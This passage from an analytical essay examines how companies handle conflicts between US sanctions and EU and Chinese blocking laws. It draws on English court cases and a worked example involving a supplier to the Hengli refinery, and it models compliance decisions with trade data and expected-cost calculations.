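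The case of AppliChem, a German chemicals maker, suggests that a foreign legal command may do little to excuse a breach. The American group Illinois Tool Works bought AppliChem in 2012 and told it to stop selling to Cuba. AppliChem continued through an intermediary, with written procedures to hide the sales. In February 2019 OFAC fined it about $5.5 million for 304 violations. The EU Blocking Statute forbade AppliChem, as a German company, to obey the American embargo on Cuba, but OFAC did not reduce the fine on that ground. The concealment makes the case an imperfect test, because a company that openly explained its conflicting obligations might be treated more leniently.

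OFAC can also remove a conflict by granting a licence, as it did for the Swiss company in Nanjing, but it decides case by case.

### English contracts and the place of performance

English courts are often asked about American sanctions because many international loans, insurance policies and shipping contracts are governed by English law. Their starting point is a 1920 Court of Appeal decision. In 1918 the English firm Ralli Brothers hired a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona at £50 a ton, half payable there on arrival. Before the ship arrived, Spain capped the freight on jute at 875 pesetas a ton, well below the agreed price. The court held that the firm did not have to pay the excess, because the payment was due in Spain and would have been illegal there.

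Under the *Ralli Bros* rule, an English court will not enforce an obligation under an English-law contract if performing it would be illegal in the place where the contract requires performance. Illegality under the law of the debtor's home country is not enough. Suppose such a contract requires a trader in Dubai to pay an Iranian seller at a bank in New York. American law forbids the bank to handle the payment, so the trader may have a defence. If the contract instead requires payment in euros in Frankfurt, American law does not make payment illegal there, and the trader cannot rely on the rule.

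An American company can be liable in England for obeying American law. In January 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan government assets held by American banks, including their foreign branches. Bankers Trust, a New York bank, refused to pay out $131 million that a Libyan state bank held at its London branch. In 1987 the English High Court ordered it to pay. English law governed the account, so the American freeze did not excuse the bank. Banks normally settle such sums through New York, but the judge held that the customer could demand cash in London, where paying was legal.

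A debtor who could have obtained a licence may also lose the protection of the rule. In 2020 Banco San Juan Internacional, a bank in Puerto Rico, sued Venezuela's state oil company in London over unpaid loans. The oil company argued that American sanctions had made payment illegal. The High Court rejected the defence, partly because the company had not applied to OFAC for a licence. A party that relies on illegality must show that it did what it reasonably could to make performance lawful.

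This duty can create a new conflict for an EU company. The company may need to seek an OFAC licence to defend itself in London, but if the sanctions come from a law listed in the Annex to the Blocking Statute, it is not allowed to apply for one without the Commission's permission. Its reasonable efforts would presumably have to start with a request for that permission, and a court should not hold it responsible for any delay by the Commission.

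### Stolen steel in Iran

Secondary sanctions do not usually make performance illegal anywhere, so the *Ralli Bros* rule is of little use to a debtor facing them. The debtor has to find its excuse in the wording of the contract. In *Mamancochet Mining v Aegis Managing Agency* (2018), cargo insurers faced a claim of about $3.8 million for steel billets that disappeared from storage in an Iranian port in 2012. Under the policy, they did not have to pay if payment "would expose" them to sanctions under UN, EU, British or American law.

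Several of the insurers had American owners, so the American ban on Iranian business applied to them. But when the High Court gave judgment on 12 October 2018, the licence for winding down Iranian business still had more than three weeks to run. The insurers argued that the clause applied if payment carried a risk of sanctions. The judge held that it applied only if payment would actually be unlawful, and that fearing officials might take a different view was not enough, so the insurers had to pay. He added that the clause would only have suspended the debt, which would have become payable again once the sanctions ended.

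The judge also commented on the EU Blocking Statute, which then applied in Britain. He saw considerable force in the argument that an insurer who relies on a sanctions clause is enforcing its contract rather than complying with American law, but he did not have to decide the point. If that argument is right, a company could avoid the Blocking Statute by writing American sanctions into its contracts. The argument has become harder to defend since the Bank Melli ruling, because Telekom also used an ordinary contractual right when it gave notice, and the Court of Justice still treated its reason for doing so as relevant.

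### Is a threat a "mandatory provision of law"?

In *Lamesa Investments v Cynergy Bank* (2020), the Court of Appeal decided whether secondary sanctions alone could excuse a debtor. Lamesa, a Cypriot company, had lent £30 million to Cynergy, a small English bank, in December 2017. Four months later OFAC designated Lamesa's ultimate owner, the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg. Under the 50 percent rule, Lamesa became subject to the same restrictions.

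Cynergy stopped paying interest to Lamesa. It was not a US person, and it could have paid in sterling without involving an American bank, so American law did not prohibit the payments. But a 2014 American law, strengthened in 2017, required the president to restrict the American correspondent accounts of foreign banks that knowingly facilitated significant transactions for certain sanctioned Russians, unless he found that doing so was against the national interest. Cynergy had such an account and feared losing it. The loan agreement provided that Cynergy would not be in default if it withheld money "in order to comply with any mandatory provision of law". Lamesa sued, and lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal.

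The judges had several reasons for including secondary sanctions:

- *The word "comply".* The EU Blocking Statute forbids companies to "comply" with American secondary sanctions, so European legislators evidently thought that a person could comply with them.
- *The purpose of the clause.* The parties knew about these sanctions when they signed. An English bank paying a Cypriot lender in sterling was unlikely to face a direct American prohibition, so a clause limited to such prohibitions would have given it little protection from American law.
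- *The cost to each side.* Cynergy still owed the money and would have to pay once the threat ended. If the clause did not apply, it could lose its access to dollars, which might ruin it.

Lamesa's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. A provision is mandatory if it requires someone to do or not do something, and the American law imposed no such requirement on Cynergy, only on the president, who had to respond in a set way if Cynergy paid. The Blocking Statute is also a doubtful guide to a private loan, since the EU worded it broadly to stop companies from giving in to American pressure, whereas Cynergy wanted to use the same wording to excuse doing so. Calling the result a postponement understates the loss to Lamesa, which had already lent £30 million and might wait years for its interest.

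The court's reading seems better for this clause, because it gives the clause a realistic purpose and because the American law set out a definite consequence for this kind of payment. It is less persuasive as a general account of what law is. The judges interpreted one contract and did not hold that foreign threats bind anyone in England, so a borrower whose contract has no such clause still has to pay.

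The two English decisions can be reconciled. In *Mamancochet*, the American licence allowed payment on the day of judgment, so the insurers could point only to a risk that officials would misapply the rules. In *Lamesa*, the law was in force and covered the payment at issue. Neither decision protects a company that refuses to pay merely because the other side looks risky.

A year after *Lamesa*, the EU's Court of Justice also accepted that a company can comply with a threat. Compliance had excused Cynergy from paying, but it would have put Telekom in breach of the Blocking Statute. The results differed partly because the statute's Annex lists American laws on Iran but none on Russia. If Cynergy's lender had been Iranian, the bank might have had a contractual defence that the Blocking Statute forbade it to use.

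How far *Lamesa* extends to designation by OFAC is also uncertain. The 2014 law required the president to impose sanctions unless he made an exception, but Executive Order 13902 only allows the Treasury to sanction people who operate in certain Iranian sectors. A debtor would find it harder to argue that a discretionary power to sanction it is a "mandatory" provision. The court's practical reasoning might still apply, because a bank may fear a discretionary designation just as much, particularly after a written warning from the Treasury.

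## Which courses of action satisfy both laws

After the Chinese order of May 2026, companies faced what Caixin Global's *Inside China's Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026) describes as two conflicting rulebooks. Usually at least one course of action satisfies both sets of rules, though it may be expensive. To find it, a company has to know exactly what each law requires, which is often narrower than "sell" or "do not sell".

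### Two consistent laws, one impossible task

Logicians write O(A) for "A is obligatory". Here there are two legal systems, so let O-US(A) mean that American law requires A, and O-China(A) that Chinese law does. A law forbids a sale if it requires that no sale take place, and permits any sale it does not forbid.

A legal system contradicts itself if it requires the same person both to make a sale and not to make it. The statements "US law forbids the sale" and "Chinese law requires the sale" do not contradict each other in this way, because they describe what two different states require, and both can be true. Each state leaves the company at least one lawful act, but there may be no act that is lawful under both.

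Conflicts between two laws take three forms:

1. *A ban and a permission.* O-US(no sale) holds, and Chinese law requires nothing either way. The company satisfies both by not selling. American courts find no "true conflict" here, as the London reinsurers learned in 1993.
2. *A ban and a forbidden reason.* O-US(no sale) holds, and so does O-China(no refusal because of American sanctions). A company that turns the customer away because it pays late satisfies both laws. One that turns it away because OFAC listed it satisfies only the American law. The two companies do the same thing, and the reason decides which of them has broken Chinese law.
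3. *Opposite commands.* O-US(no sale) and O-China(sale) both hold, so no reason for refusing can help. Sensor Nederland was in this position in 1982, once the court in The Hague had ordered it to deliver the geophones.

Two laws make compliance impossible for every company only when one requires what the other forbids. Blocking statutes usually forbid a company to refuse business because of the sanctions, so a company with its own reason to refuse can obey both laws. A company whose only reason is the sanctions would have to sell, which American law forbids. It is in the same position as Sensor, which a Dutch court ordered to deliver goods despite an American embargo.

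Secondary sanctions do not fit any of these forms because they forbid nothing. If a foreign company sells to a sanctioned refinery without any American link, US law does not prohibit the sale (O-US(no sale) is false), so the sale satisfies both laws even though OFAC may punish the company for it.

Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) suggests that the American and Chinese commands may hardly overlap. The law firm thinks the Chinese order mainly targets secondary sanctions and appears to leave primary sanctions alone. If so, the order applies only where a company risks American sanctions for a deal that American law does not forbid. A company could then refuse payment in dollars because American law forbids it, but could not refuse payment in renminbi.

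Relying on this would be risky. The firm makes an exception for primary sanctions applied outside the United States, and Beijing may well decide that a dollar payment between two companies in China falls into that category. Morrison Foerster does not make this distinction and warns that anyone in China who freezes the refineries' assets or stops supplying them could face penalties.

### A contract up for renewal

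Suppose a German chemicals group has a subsidiary registered in Dalian that sells water-treatment chemicals to Hengli, the largest of the five refineries. The contract expires on 31 December 2026. Hengli pays in dollars, and the sales director who would sign the renewal is an American citizen. The group has no American owner, the chemicals contain nothing American, and the EU has not sanctioned Hengli. Because the subsidiary is registered in China, the Chinese order binds it.

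EU law matters little in this example. The EU Blocking Statute binds the German parent but not the subsidiary, and it probably does not cover Executive Order 13902. OFAC designated Hengli under that order, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran's Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet*.

| Course | US law | EU law | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew on the same terms | Forbidden, because a US bank and a US citizen take part | Allowed | Allowed |
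| Refuse, citing the sanctions | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden by the order |
| Refuse for an independent commercial reason | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the reason is genuine |
| Delay, and apply for an OFAC licence or a MOFCOM exemption | Allowed | Probably allowed | Applying for an exemption is allowed, but the delay may count as observing the sanctions |
| Renew in renminbi with no US person involved | Not forbidden, but OFAC may designate the subsidiary | Allowed | Allowed |
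| Leave the market | Allowed | Probably allowed, whatever the reason | Allowed for commercial reasons, doubtful if the sanctions are the reason |

If OFAC had instead used Executive Order 13846, which cites laws in the Annex, the parent would also breach EU law if it told the subsidiary to refuse because of the sanctions. It would need the Commission's permission before asking OFAC for a licence.

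Renewing on the same terms is the only course that American law clearly forbids. OFAC could penalise the subsidiary for causing a US person's violation, and the sales director could also be personally liable. In September 2026 an individual agreed to pay $1,427,230 over consulting work for an Iranian software company, according to OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

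### A reason of one's own

Refusing for a commercial reason is the only course in the table that avoids both a violation and the threat of designation without anyone's permission, but the company must actually have such a reason. A fair test is whether the subsidiary would have refused if OFAC had never listed Hengli. Suppose the subsidiary drops any customer that pays more than 60 days late and has dropped two others that year. If Hengli is 90 days late, the subsidiary can refuse the renewal and truthfully give a Chinese judge the late payment as its reason.

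If Hengli has always paid on time, a manager who writes "late payment" in the file only conceals the breach. The subsidiary still refused because of the sanctions, which violates the order, and the false record would damage its defence if an email about OFAC were discovered. European judges have already examined the timing of a bank's decision instead of simply accepting its stated policy, and a Chinese judge could do the same.

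Real decisions are often harder to classify. The Straits Times' *US sanctions on China oil giant turn up heat on teapot refiners* reports that at least two of Hengli's petrochemical customers in Asia cancelled their orders soon after the designation. Suppose more followed and the subsidiary began to doubt that Hengli could pay. The sanctions would have caused the doubt, but a careful supplier would refuse credit to any customer that might be unable to pay. The doubt looks like an independent reason, since the subsidiary is judging Hengli's finances and not obeying Washington. It would be more convincing if the subsidiary first offered to sell for cash in advance. The appeal court in Hamburg suggested a stricter test, under which an economic reason is safe only if it has no specific connection with the sanctions.

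The subsidiary may also have two reasons for refusing, each sufficient on its own. Stephenson Harwood says the order targets companies that refuse "solely on the basis of U.S. sanctions", which would protect a refusal with a genuine second reason. But the order does not contain the word "solely". The Shanghai court was also not persuaded by the Singapore carrier's argument that any cargo for Venezuela called for caution.

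CTILS published a more lenient view from the Chinese firm Global Law Office. The firm says that ending a deal does not normally breach the order if a designation has made the deal impossible to perform in practice, but that companies must not refuse business they could have carried out. This might help a company if no bank would carry Hengli's payments in any currency, but not a subsidiary that could accept renminbi from a nearby bank.

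The group's reasons also matter if it leaves the market. If it closes its whole Chinese water-treatment business because that business is losing money, Hengli has no more grounds for complaint than any other customer. If it closes the business while it is profitable, to escape the choice over Hengli, the sanctions are the reason for the closure. The group could argue that it was avoiding both laws rather than obeying either, but no published Chinese decision seems to have tested that argument.

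### Taking the Americans out of the deal

The subsidiary could instead renew in renminbi and let a Chinese colleague negotiate and sign. Hengli would probably agree, since it announced two days after its designation that it would settle its crude purchases in yuan. The sales director, a US person, would then have to take no part in the deal. If she still approved the price by telephone, she would be taking part, and the colleague's signature would only conceal her role.

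Executive Order 13902 also prohibits any transaction that "evades or avoids" its prohibitions. The better reading is that this clause does not cover a genuine switch to renminbi, even one made to avoid the order. As printed in the Federal Register, the order freezes property that is in the United States or held by US persons. A sale that involves neither is outside the prohibition, so switching its currency evades nothing. The clause would apply if the subsidiary took renminbi on paper but had Hengli send dollars through a trading company in Dubai.

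The subsidiary still risks designation. The order lets the Treasury sanction anyone who has provided "goods or services to or in support of" a person blocked under it, which covers sellers of water-treatment chemicals. This clause does not require a significant sale or knowledge on the seller's part, though other parts of the order do. The subsidiary therefore cannot safely assume that OFAC will ignore a small contract.

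Its Chinese bank has slightly more protection, because the Treasury can restrict the bank's American accounts only if the bank knowingly handled a significant transaction. Yuan payments are less visible to American authorities (Fortune, 2026), so OFAC is less likely to notice the sale. But paying in yuan does not change what OFAC may do if it notices, and deliberate concealment would count against the bank.

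The likelihood of a designation is hard to estimate. OFAC's *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026) warns foreign companies about "certain transactions" with the five refineries without specifying which ones. The service companies it mentions as earlier targets, such as port terminals in Shandong and cargo inspectors, had helped to deliver Iranian oil. A firm that treats a refinery's water is less directly involved with the oil. But the Treasury has become more willing to act against businesses in third countries. In early September 2026, for example, OFAC froze the American assets of a Turkish bank, Golden Global, for giving Iran access to international banking, according to Mondaq's *US Government Announces New Iran Sanctions Measures*.

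If OFAC designated the subsidiary, the German parent would not automatically be listed, because the 50 percent rule covers companies that a listed company owns, not its owners. But the parent's American staff and banks could no longer deal with the subsidiary.

### Asking for permission

Either an OFAC licence or a MOFCOM exemption would resolve the conflict. The licence would cancel O-US(no sale), so the subsidiary could keep supplying Hengli for dollars. The exemption would cancel the Chinese ban on refusing to supply Hengli because of the sanctions, so the subsidiary could stop. Which one it should seek depends on whether it wants to keep the customer.

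| | OFAC licence | MOFCOM exemption | European Commission authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Dealing despite American sanctions | Refusing because of the sanctions named in the order | Obeying an American law listed in the Annex |
| What the applicant must show | Grounds to overcome a presumption of denial in Iran-related cases | The Rules set no test | Serious damage to itself or the EU |
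| Deadline for a decision | None | 30 days after the ministry accepts the application | None |
| Use in the Hengli renewal | Would allow the dollar contract | Would allow an open refusal | Probably not needed |

OFAC adopted the presumption of denial on 10 September 2026, with exceptions where the law requires a licence and in circumstances such as danger to life or the environment. The notice does not specify whether a sale to a Chinese refinery counts as Iran-related, but Hengli's designation rests on an Iran order, so it probably does. The subsidiary might still get a licence if Hengli's waste water would poison a river without the chemicals. An ordinary loss of business is unlikely to be enough.

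For the renminbi contract, the subsidiary would be seeking an assurance that OFAC will not designate it. A licence is the wrong instrument because American law does not prohibit the contract.

The subsidiary's chances of getting an exemption from MOFCOM are harder to judge. Fortune reports that the ministry may grant one if complying with the order would cause exceptional hardship or inconvenience, whereas Global Law Office describes exemptions as being for companies for which following the American sanctions is "objectively unavoidable". The subsidiary would struggle to meet the second, stricter standard because it can sell in renminbi. Its best argument would be that a designation could damage the group's American business, supported by a letter from its bank.

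The subsidiary should apply in the autumn, because even a quick decision on a December application may come too late. If it applies on 1 December and the ministry accepts the application on 10 December, the answer could come as late as 9 January, nine days after the contract expires. If the subsidiary lets the contract lapse while it waits, Hengli can say that the subsidiary has already refused because of the sanctions. If it extends the contract for a month in renminbi, it complies with Chinese law but risks designation during that month.

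An application to OFAC might seem to breach the Chinese order, which forbids anyone to "recognize" the sanctions. The Nanjing case suggests that Chinese judges tolerate applications made to pay or supply the Chinese company, since the Supreme People's Court put that settlement in its case database. Stephenson Harwood likewise advises companies to write a duty to seek OFAC licences and MOFCOM exemptions into their contracts. But the Nanjing settlement came before the order, and Chinese authorities would be less receptive to a request for permission to wind a contract down.

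A regulator can also withdraw a permission. On 22 June 2026, after a short-lived understanding between Washington and Tehran, OFAC issued a general licence that eased restrictions on trade in Iranian oil and petrochemicals. National Law Review's *United States Reverses Course on Iran* (2026) reports that OFAC had revoked it by early July. A buyer that relied on the licence to sign a one-year contract would have lost its protection within weeks.

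### If the contract is already running

If the other facts stay the same but the contract with Hengli runs until the end of 2027 and is governed by Chinese law, several of these courses are no longer available. Chinese law would then require the subsidiary to deliver, as well as forbidding it to refuse for one particular reason.

A supplier can decline to renew a contract because of a new business strategy or a thin profit margin, but neither these reasons nor leaving the market releases it from deliveries it has already promised. To stop those deliveries, the subsidiary needs a reason that the contract or Chinese contract law recognises, such as Hengli's failure to pay. It cannot stop while it waits for an official answer, because every missed delivery is a breach unless the contract allows it to suspend. If it cites the sanctions as its reason for stopping, it violates the order as well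 as the contract.

An exemption from MOFCOM becomes much less useful, because it would release the subsidiary from the ministry's order but presumably not from its own promise to supply Hengli, which could still sue for the undelivered chemicals.

That leaves three ways to satisfy both laws. The subsidiary can deliver for renminbi without involving any US person, persuade OFAC to license the dollar contract, or persuade Hengli to release it from the contract. The first and third need Hengli's consent. If Hengli insists on dollars and OFAC refuses a licence, the subsidiary faces contradictory commands, because the contract requires a delivery for dollars that American law forbids. It could ask a Chinese court to let it accept renminbi, but it would have to keep delivering in the meantime or risk breaching the contract.

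American law makes little allowance for contracts already signed. Executive Order 13902 expressly overrides those made before January 2020 and has no exception for later ones. On the day it designated Hengli, OFAC did issue a licence, *General License V* (2026), which allowed people to wind down their dealings until 24 May, but any payment to Hengli had to go into a frozen account in the United States.

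For the last three weeks of that period, the licence and the Chinese order were both in force. A supplier that used the licence to end its contract, and returned Hengli's deposit to a frozen account as the licence required, would have violated the Chinese order. OFAC's *General License AA*, for another blocked company, La Nivernaise de Raffinage, was more useful because until 23 October it let people either maintain or wind down contracts that were in force on 24 August 2026. Similar wording for Hengli would have postponed the conflict for its existing suppliers.

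The conflict is sharper for a US person. Suppose an American bank's Shanghai branch holds a deposit from Hengli, and Hengli asks for its money back. American law requires the bank to freeze the deposit, while the deposit contract requires it to pay. Changing the currency or the staff would not help, because the bank itself is the US person. Without a licence, the bank cannot satisfy both laws unless Hengli agrees to leave the money where it is.

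Most of the lawful courses are available only when a contract comes up for renewal, so a supplier that expects trouble can keep its contracts short. A six-month term gives it regular chances to leave for a commercial reason, without relying on a sanctions clause that a Chinese court might disregard. But the supplier should use the same term for all its refinery customers. If it shortened only the contracts of refineries that OFAC had listed, Hengli could argue that the shorter term was a way of observing the sanctions.

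## Which law companies obey, and what that gives the states

Most European companies caught between American sanctions on Iran and the EU Blocking Statute have obeyed the sanctions. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from €20.7 billion in 2017, the last full year before the United States left the nuclear deal, to €5.1 billion in 2019, according to Eurostat data in *EU condemns Iran's bloody crackdown* (Yanatma, 2026). EU law still allowed most of that trade.

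### European companies leave Iran

Trade had also collapsed between 2011 and 2013, when the EU had strong sanctions of its own, falling about 77 percent from more than €27 billion to €6.1 billion. After 2017 it fell 75 percent, so American sanctions alone seem to have done nearly as much damage as American and European sanctions together. The comparison is rough, because Iran also had less money for European goods once its oil sales fell. Trade has not recovered, and the European Commission puts it at €3.7 billion in 2025.

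The large companies left first. FDD's *Foreign Investment in Iran* (2018), a memo from an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, covered 232 companies and business associations four months after the American withdrawal. It classed 71 as planning to leave, 19 as planning to stay and 142 as undecided or silent. Some of the 19 hardly had to choose, because American sanctions generally exempt food and medicine. The Dutch institute Clingendael estimates that European companies gave up at least €38 billion in profits and deals, most of it French. FDD and Clingendael classify some companies differently. FDD lists Lufthansa as continuing its flights to Iran, while Clingendael counts it among the companies that left.

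The French oil company Total was unusually open about its reasons for leaving Iran. It had signed a contract in July 2017 to develop part of the South Pars gas field and had spent less than €40 million on it. In its May 2018 statement, *US withdrawal from the JCPOA*, Total said that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, that Americans held over 30 percent of its shares, and that it had more than $10 billion invested in the United States. It would stay only if the US government gave it a waiver. It did not get one, and in August it told the Iranian authorities that it was leaving, according to DW's *French energy giant Total officially pulls out of Iran*.

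The carmaker PSA had about a third of the Iranian market and sold no cars in the United States. It still suspended its investment in Iran in June 2018, and played down the loss by pointing out that the country brought in less than one percent of its turnover (Euronews (2018)). Presumably PSA was worried about its banks and investors. Its rival Renault was the only European company among the world's 500 largest that said it would resist, according to FDD, but by July its chief operating officer was also talking about suspending operations.

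SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, cut off some Iranian banks on 5 November 2018, the day the American oil and banking sanctions returned. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reports that the United States had threatened SWIFT with sanctions and that the EU had tried to use the Blocking Statute to stop it from complying. SWIFT said only that it had acted for the "stability and integrity of the global financial system". Even the EU's own European Investment Bank, which had been asked by Brussels to support trade with Iran, was reluctant to do so because it raises money on American markets.

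China had no blocking law in 2018, yet its trade with Iran held up better. Clingendael reports that this trade fell by 30 to 40 percent between the summers of 2018 and 2019, though the official data probably omit some oil that reached China through Malaysia. Having a blocking law evidently mattered less than how much a country's companies needed the United States.

### A payment channel with one payment

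European governments also tried to remove the need for a bank willing to take the risk. In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom founded INSTEX, a company meant to offset European purchases from Iran against European sales to Iran. If a German firm owed an Iranian pistachio grower €1 million and an Iranian hospital owed a French drug maker the same amount, INSTEX would have the German firm pay the drug maker. A sister company in Iran would have the hospital pay the grower, so no money would cross the Iranian border.

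INSTEX completed only one transaction, the sale of about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medicine in March 2020. Its ten shareholder governments voted to dissolve it three years later. The British foreign ministry blamed Iran, which it said had blocked every other proposal for political reasons (FCDO, *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX*, 2023).

Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* puts most of the blame on the Europeans. Its author had co-written a 2018 paper arguing for such a company, so he had reason to defend the idea, but his main criticism is easy to check. Offsetting can cover trade in each direction only up to the value of the smaller flow, and once European refiners stopped buying Iranian oil in 2019, Europe sold far more to Iran than it bought. In 2025, for example, EU exports were worth about €3 billion and imports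 €0.8 billion. INSTEX could have offset at most €0.8 billion. Iran would have needed another source of euros for the remaining €2.2 billion, and the governments never arranged one.

Both accounts can be true. Iran did obstruct the channel, and it had little to gain from a channel that excluded oil.

### Refusing what nobody has forbidden

Trade figures cannot show how much lawful business companies refuse, because a fall in trade can combine sales that were forbidden, sales that became unprofitable and sales that someone was afraid to make. Researchers have used more detailed data to separate some of these.

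In The Conversation's *Financial sanctions*, researchers summarise their study of lending by German banks between 2002 and 2015. They used the records of Germany's central bank to compare banks in Germany with their branches and subsidiaries abroad. When a country came under sanctions, banks in Germany cut their lending to it sharply. Affiliates in places outside the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, increased theirs by an average of 95 percent relative to German banks in its member jurisdictions. The figure was 151 percent in places the task force had blacklisted. The same banking groups behaved differently depending on what checks cost and how likely punishment was. The study covers sanctions of all kinds, so it shows how banks respond to enforcement but does not measure overcompliance.

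Montes (2026), in *The Extraterritoriality of Smart Sanctions*, recorded the address and listing date of every company and organisation the EU has sanctioned since 2001. Of those listed under the EU's Iran programme, 44 percent were outside Iran. He matched the sanctioned companies and organisations to the products they made and estimated that extraterritorial sanctions cut trade in those products by 38 percent. He also found that a company tied to a sanctioned business was itself listed about two years later on average, which gives others in the same trade time to back away. The working paper covers European sanctions, and the response to American ones may well be larger.

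*Friendly Fire* (2020), Crozet and Hinz's study of the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea, came closer to documenting overcompliance. Most of the exports that Western countries lost were products that Russia's retaliatory embargo did not cover, and Crozet and Hinz suspected that banks had become less willing to finance any trade with Russia.

Companies have shown the same caution toward the sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court. The French judge Nicolas Guillou told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. These are American companies, and American law required them to drop him. But he said that banks elsewhere, which that law did not bind, had also shut him out. According to *Delo*, companies in Slovenia, the home of his sanctioned colleague Beti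 Hohler, have also been cautious.

### When does refusing pay?

A simple rule accounts for most of this. Let *p* be the chance that the American authorities act against a company for keeping a customer, and *L* what the company would then lose. If it drops the customer, it faces a fine *F* under the blocking law with a chance of *q*, expects to pay damages *D*, and gives up the value of the deal, *V*. A company that cares only about money refuses the deal when

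*p* × *L* > *q* × *F* + *D* + *V*

The choice flips when *p* equals the right-hand side divided by *L*.

Telekom Deutschland had little to lose by cutting off Bank Melli's telephone lines in November 2018. The contracts brought in about €2,000 a month and could have run until January 2021, which made them worth at most about €52,000. The maximum German fine for breaching the EU blocking statute is €500,000. Even if Telekom had been certain to receive the maximum fine, cutting off the bank would have cost it about €552,000, excluding any damages.

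The loss on the American side is much harder to estimate. Deutsche Telekom earned roughly half of its 2018 turnover of about €75 billion in the United States. For each of three possible losses, the table shows the probability of American action above which Telekom should have refused.

| Loss from American action | If the maximum German fine is certain | If no fine is expected |
|---|---|---|
| €37.5 billion (a year's American turnover) | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 720,000 |
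| €1 billion | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 19,000 |
| €10 million | 1 in 18 | 1 in 190 |

The first row overstates the American threat, since lost turnover is not lost profit and Washington was unlikely to expel a telephone company over one bank's lines. But nobody at Telekom could have told a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, and if the company expected no German fine, either risk would have made refusing cheaper. If Telekom had put the chance of losing its American turnover at 1 in 1,000, Germany would have needed a fine of about €37 million, 75 times the legal maximum, to change the company's decision. The German fine is most likely to change the decision in the last row, where the American penalty is modest.

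The second column is also more realistic than the first. Authorities seldom punish anyone for obeying American sanctions. Tehran Bureau reports that Dutch prosecutors declined to pursue a company that had voluntarily disclosed its Iranian exports to the American authorities.

Customers' lawsuits have had more effect. After an American investment firm bought the Dutch software company Exact, Exact ended its agreement with a distributor serving Cuba, and a court in The Hague ordered it to continue. Italian judges stopped a bank from dropping a client with Iranian partners, and made another bank release a frozen Iranian payment. Such orders also change a company's calculation, because they leave it with both the customer and the American risk. If Telekom had expected a 50% chance of such an order, refusing to serve the customer would have removed only half of the risk, and the first figure in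 the table would have risen from 1 in 68,000 to about 1 in 36,000. Telekom would still have refused unless the American risk was very small.

The rule explains even more easily why the judges lost their accounts. The Blocking Statute does not list the American order against the Court, so a European bank expects no fine under the statute for dropping a judge. If the account earns the bank €200 a year and American action could cost it €10 million, the bank is better off closing the account whenever the annual risk of such action is above 1 in 50,000.

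The figures are very different for a company that depends on China, such as a hypothetical machinery maker with €350 million of its yearly sales there. A contract with one of the five refineries is worth €2 million, and the company expects to pay €3 million in damages if it refuses the contract. If the United States acted against it, losing American sales and dollar accounts would cost it €100 million. The Blocking Rules set no maximum fine, and Beijing has other ways to restrict a company's trade, so suppose that in the worst case the company loses a year of Chinese sales.

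- If the chance of that is 1 percent, refusing costs €8.5 million in expectation, and the company refuses only when it puts the chance of American action above 8.5 percent.
- If the chance is 10 percent, refusing costs €40 million, and the choice flips at 40 percent.
- Above about 27 percent, the company keeps the refinery even if American action is certain.

These figures are invented, but they show why a Chinese order can influence companies that a European statute could not. They also leave out managers who obey a law because it is the law, or who fear prison more than lost profit. Every large company has such managers, and the rule will predict their decisions badly.

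### Two governments bid for one bank

Governments can do the same calculation and adjust their threats. Suppose a bank earns $2 million from a refinery. Washington sets the expected penalty for keeping the refinery as a client, and Beijing sets the expected penalty for dropping it. The bank drops the refinery if the American penalty exceeds the Chinese one by more than $2 million.

| | Beijing sets 0 | Beijing sets 12 |
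|---|---|---|
| **Washington sets 1** | The bank keeps the refinery | The bank keeps the refinery |
| **Washington sets 10** | The bank drops the refinery | The bank keeps the refinery |

If threats had no downside for the governments making them, neither government would stop there. Washington would answer 12 with 15, Beijing would answer 15 with 20, and they would continue until each had threatened everything the bank could lose in its country. The bank would then side with the country where it had more to lose, as it might have done at the start. The bank does the same business in the top left and bottom right of the table, but in the bottom right it also faces an expected American penalty of 10.

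When a company ignores a threat, the government that made it may harm its own interests by carrying it out. If the bank keeps the refinery as a customer, Beijing has nothing to punish, while Washington has to sanction the bank or admit that it was bluffing. Sanctioning a large Chinese bank would disrupt American trade and invite retaliation. The EU has a different problem, because a German fine for leaving Iran would hurt a business that the Blocking Statute is supposed to protect, whereas Washington's penalties fall mostly on foreigners. Companies know this, so a moderate penalty that a government is willing to impose can influence them more than a ruinous one they don't expect it to use.

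Governments can also pay for cooperation. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model a sanctioning country, its target, and a third country that both sides want as an ally. Using this model, they estimate that sanctions on Russian oil could have been about 70 percent more effective if China and India had acted on their own rather than together with Russia, or if the sanctioning countries had made them a better offer. The model covers tariffs and payments between governments, so the estimate does not apply to threats against banks. The results do suggest that raising penalties may not be the cheapest way to win over China.

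### The contest of 2026

In the game, companies obey the law with the larger expected penalty, and governments keep raising their penalties. Events between April and December 2026 fit the prediction about companies reasonably well, though the evidence is thin.

When OFAC designated Hengli Petrochemical on 24 April, companies could expect almost no penalty from China for cutting ties with it. Beijing had always denounced such sanctions but quietly let its largest companies comply, according to Fortune's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026). At least two of Hengli's customers elsewhere in Asia cancelled orders within days.

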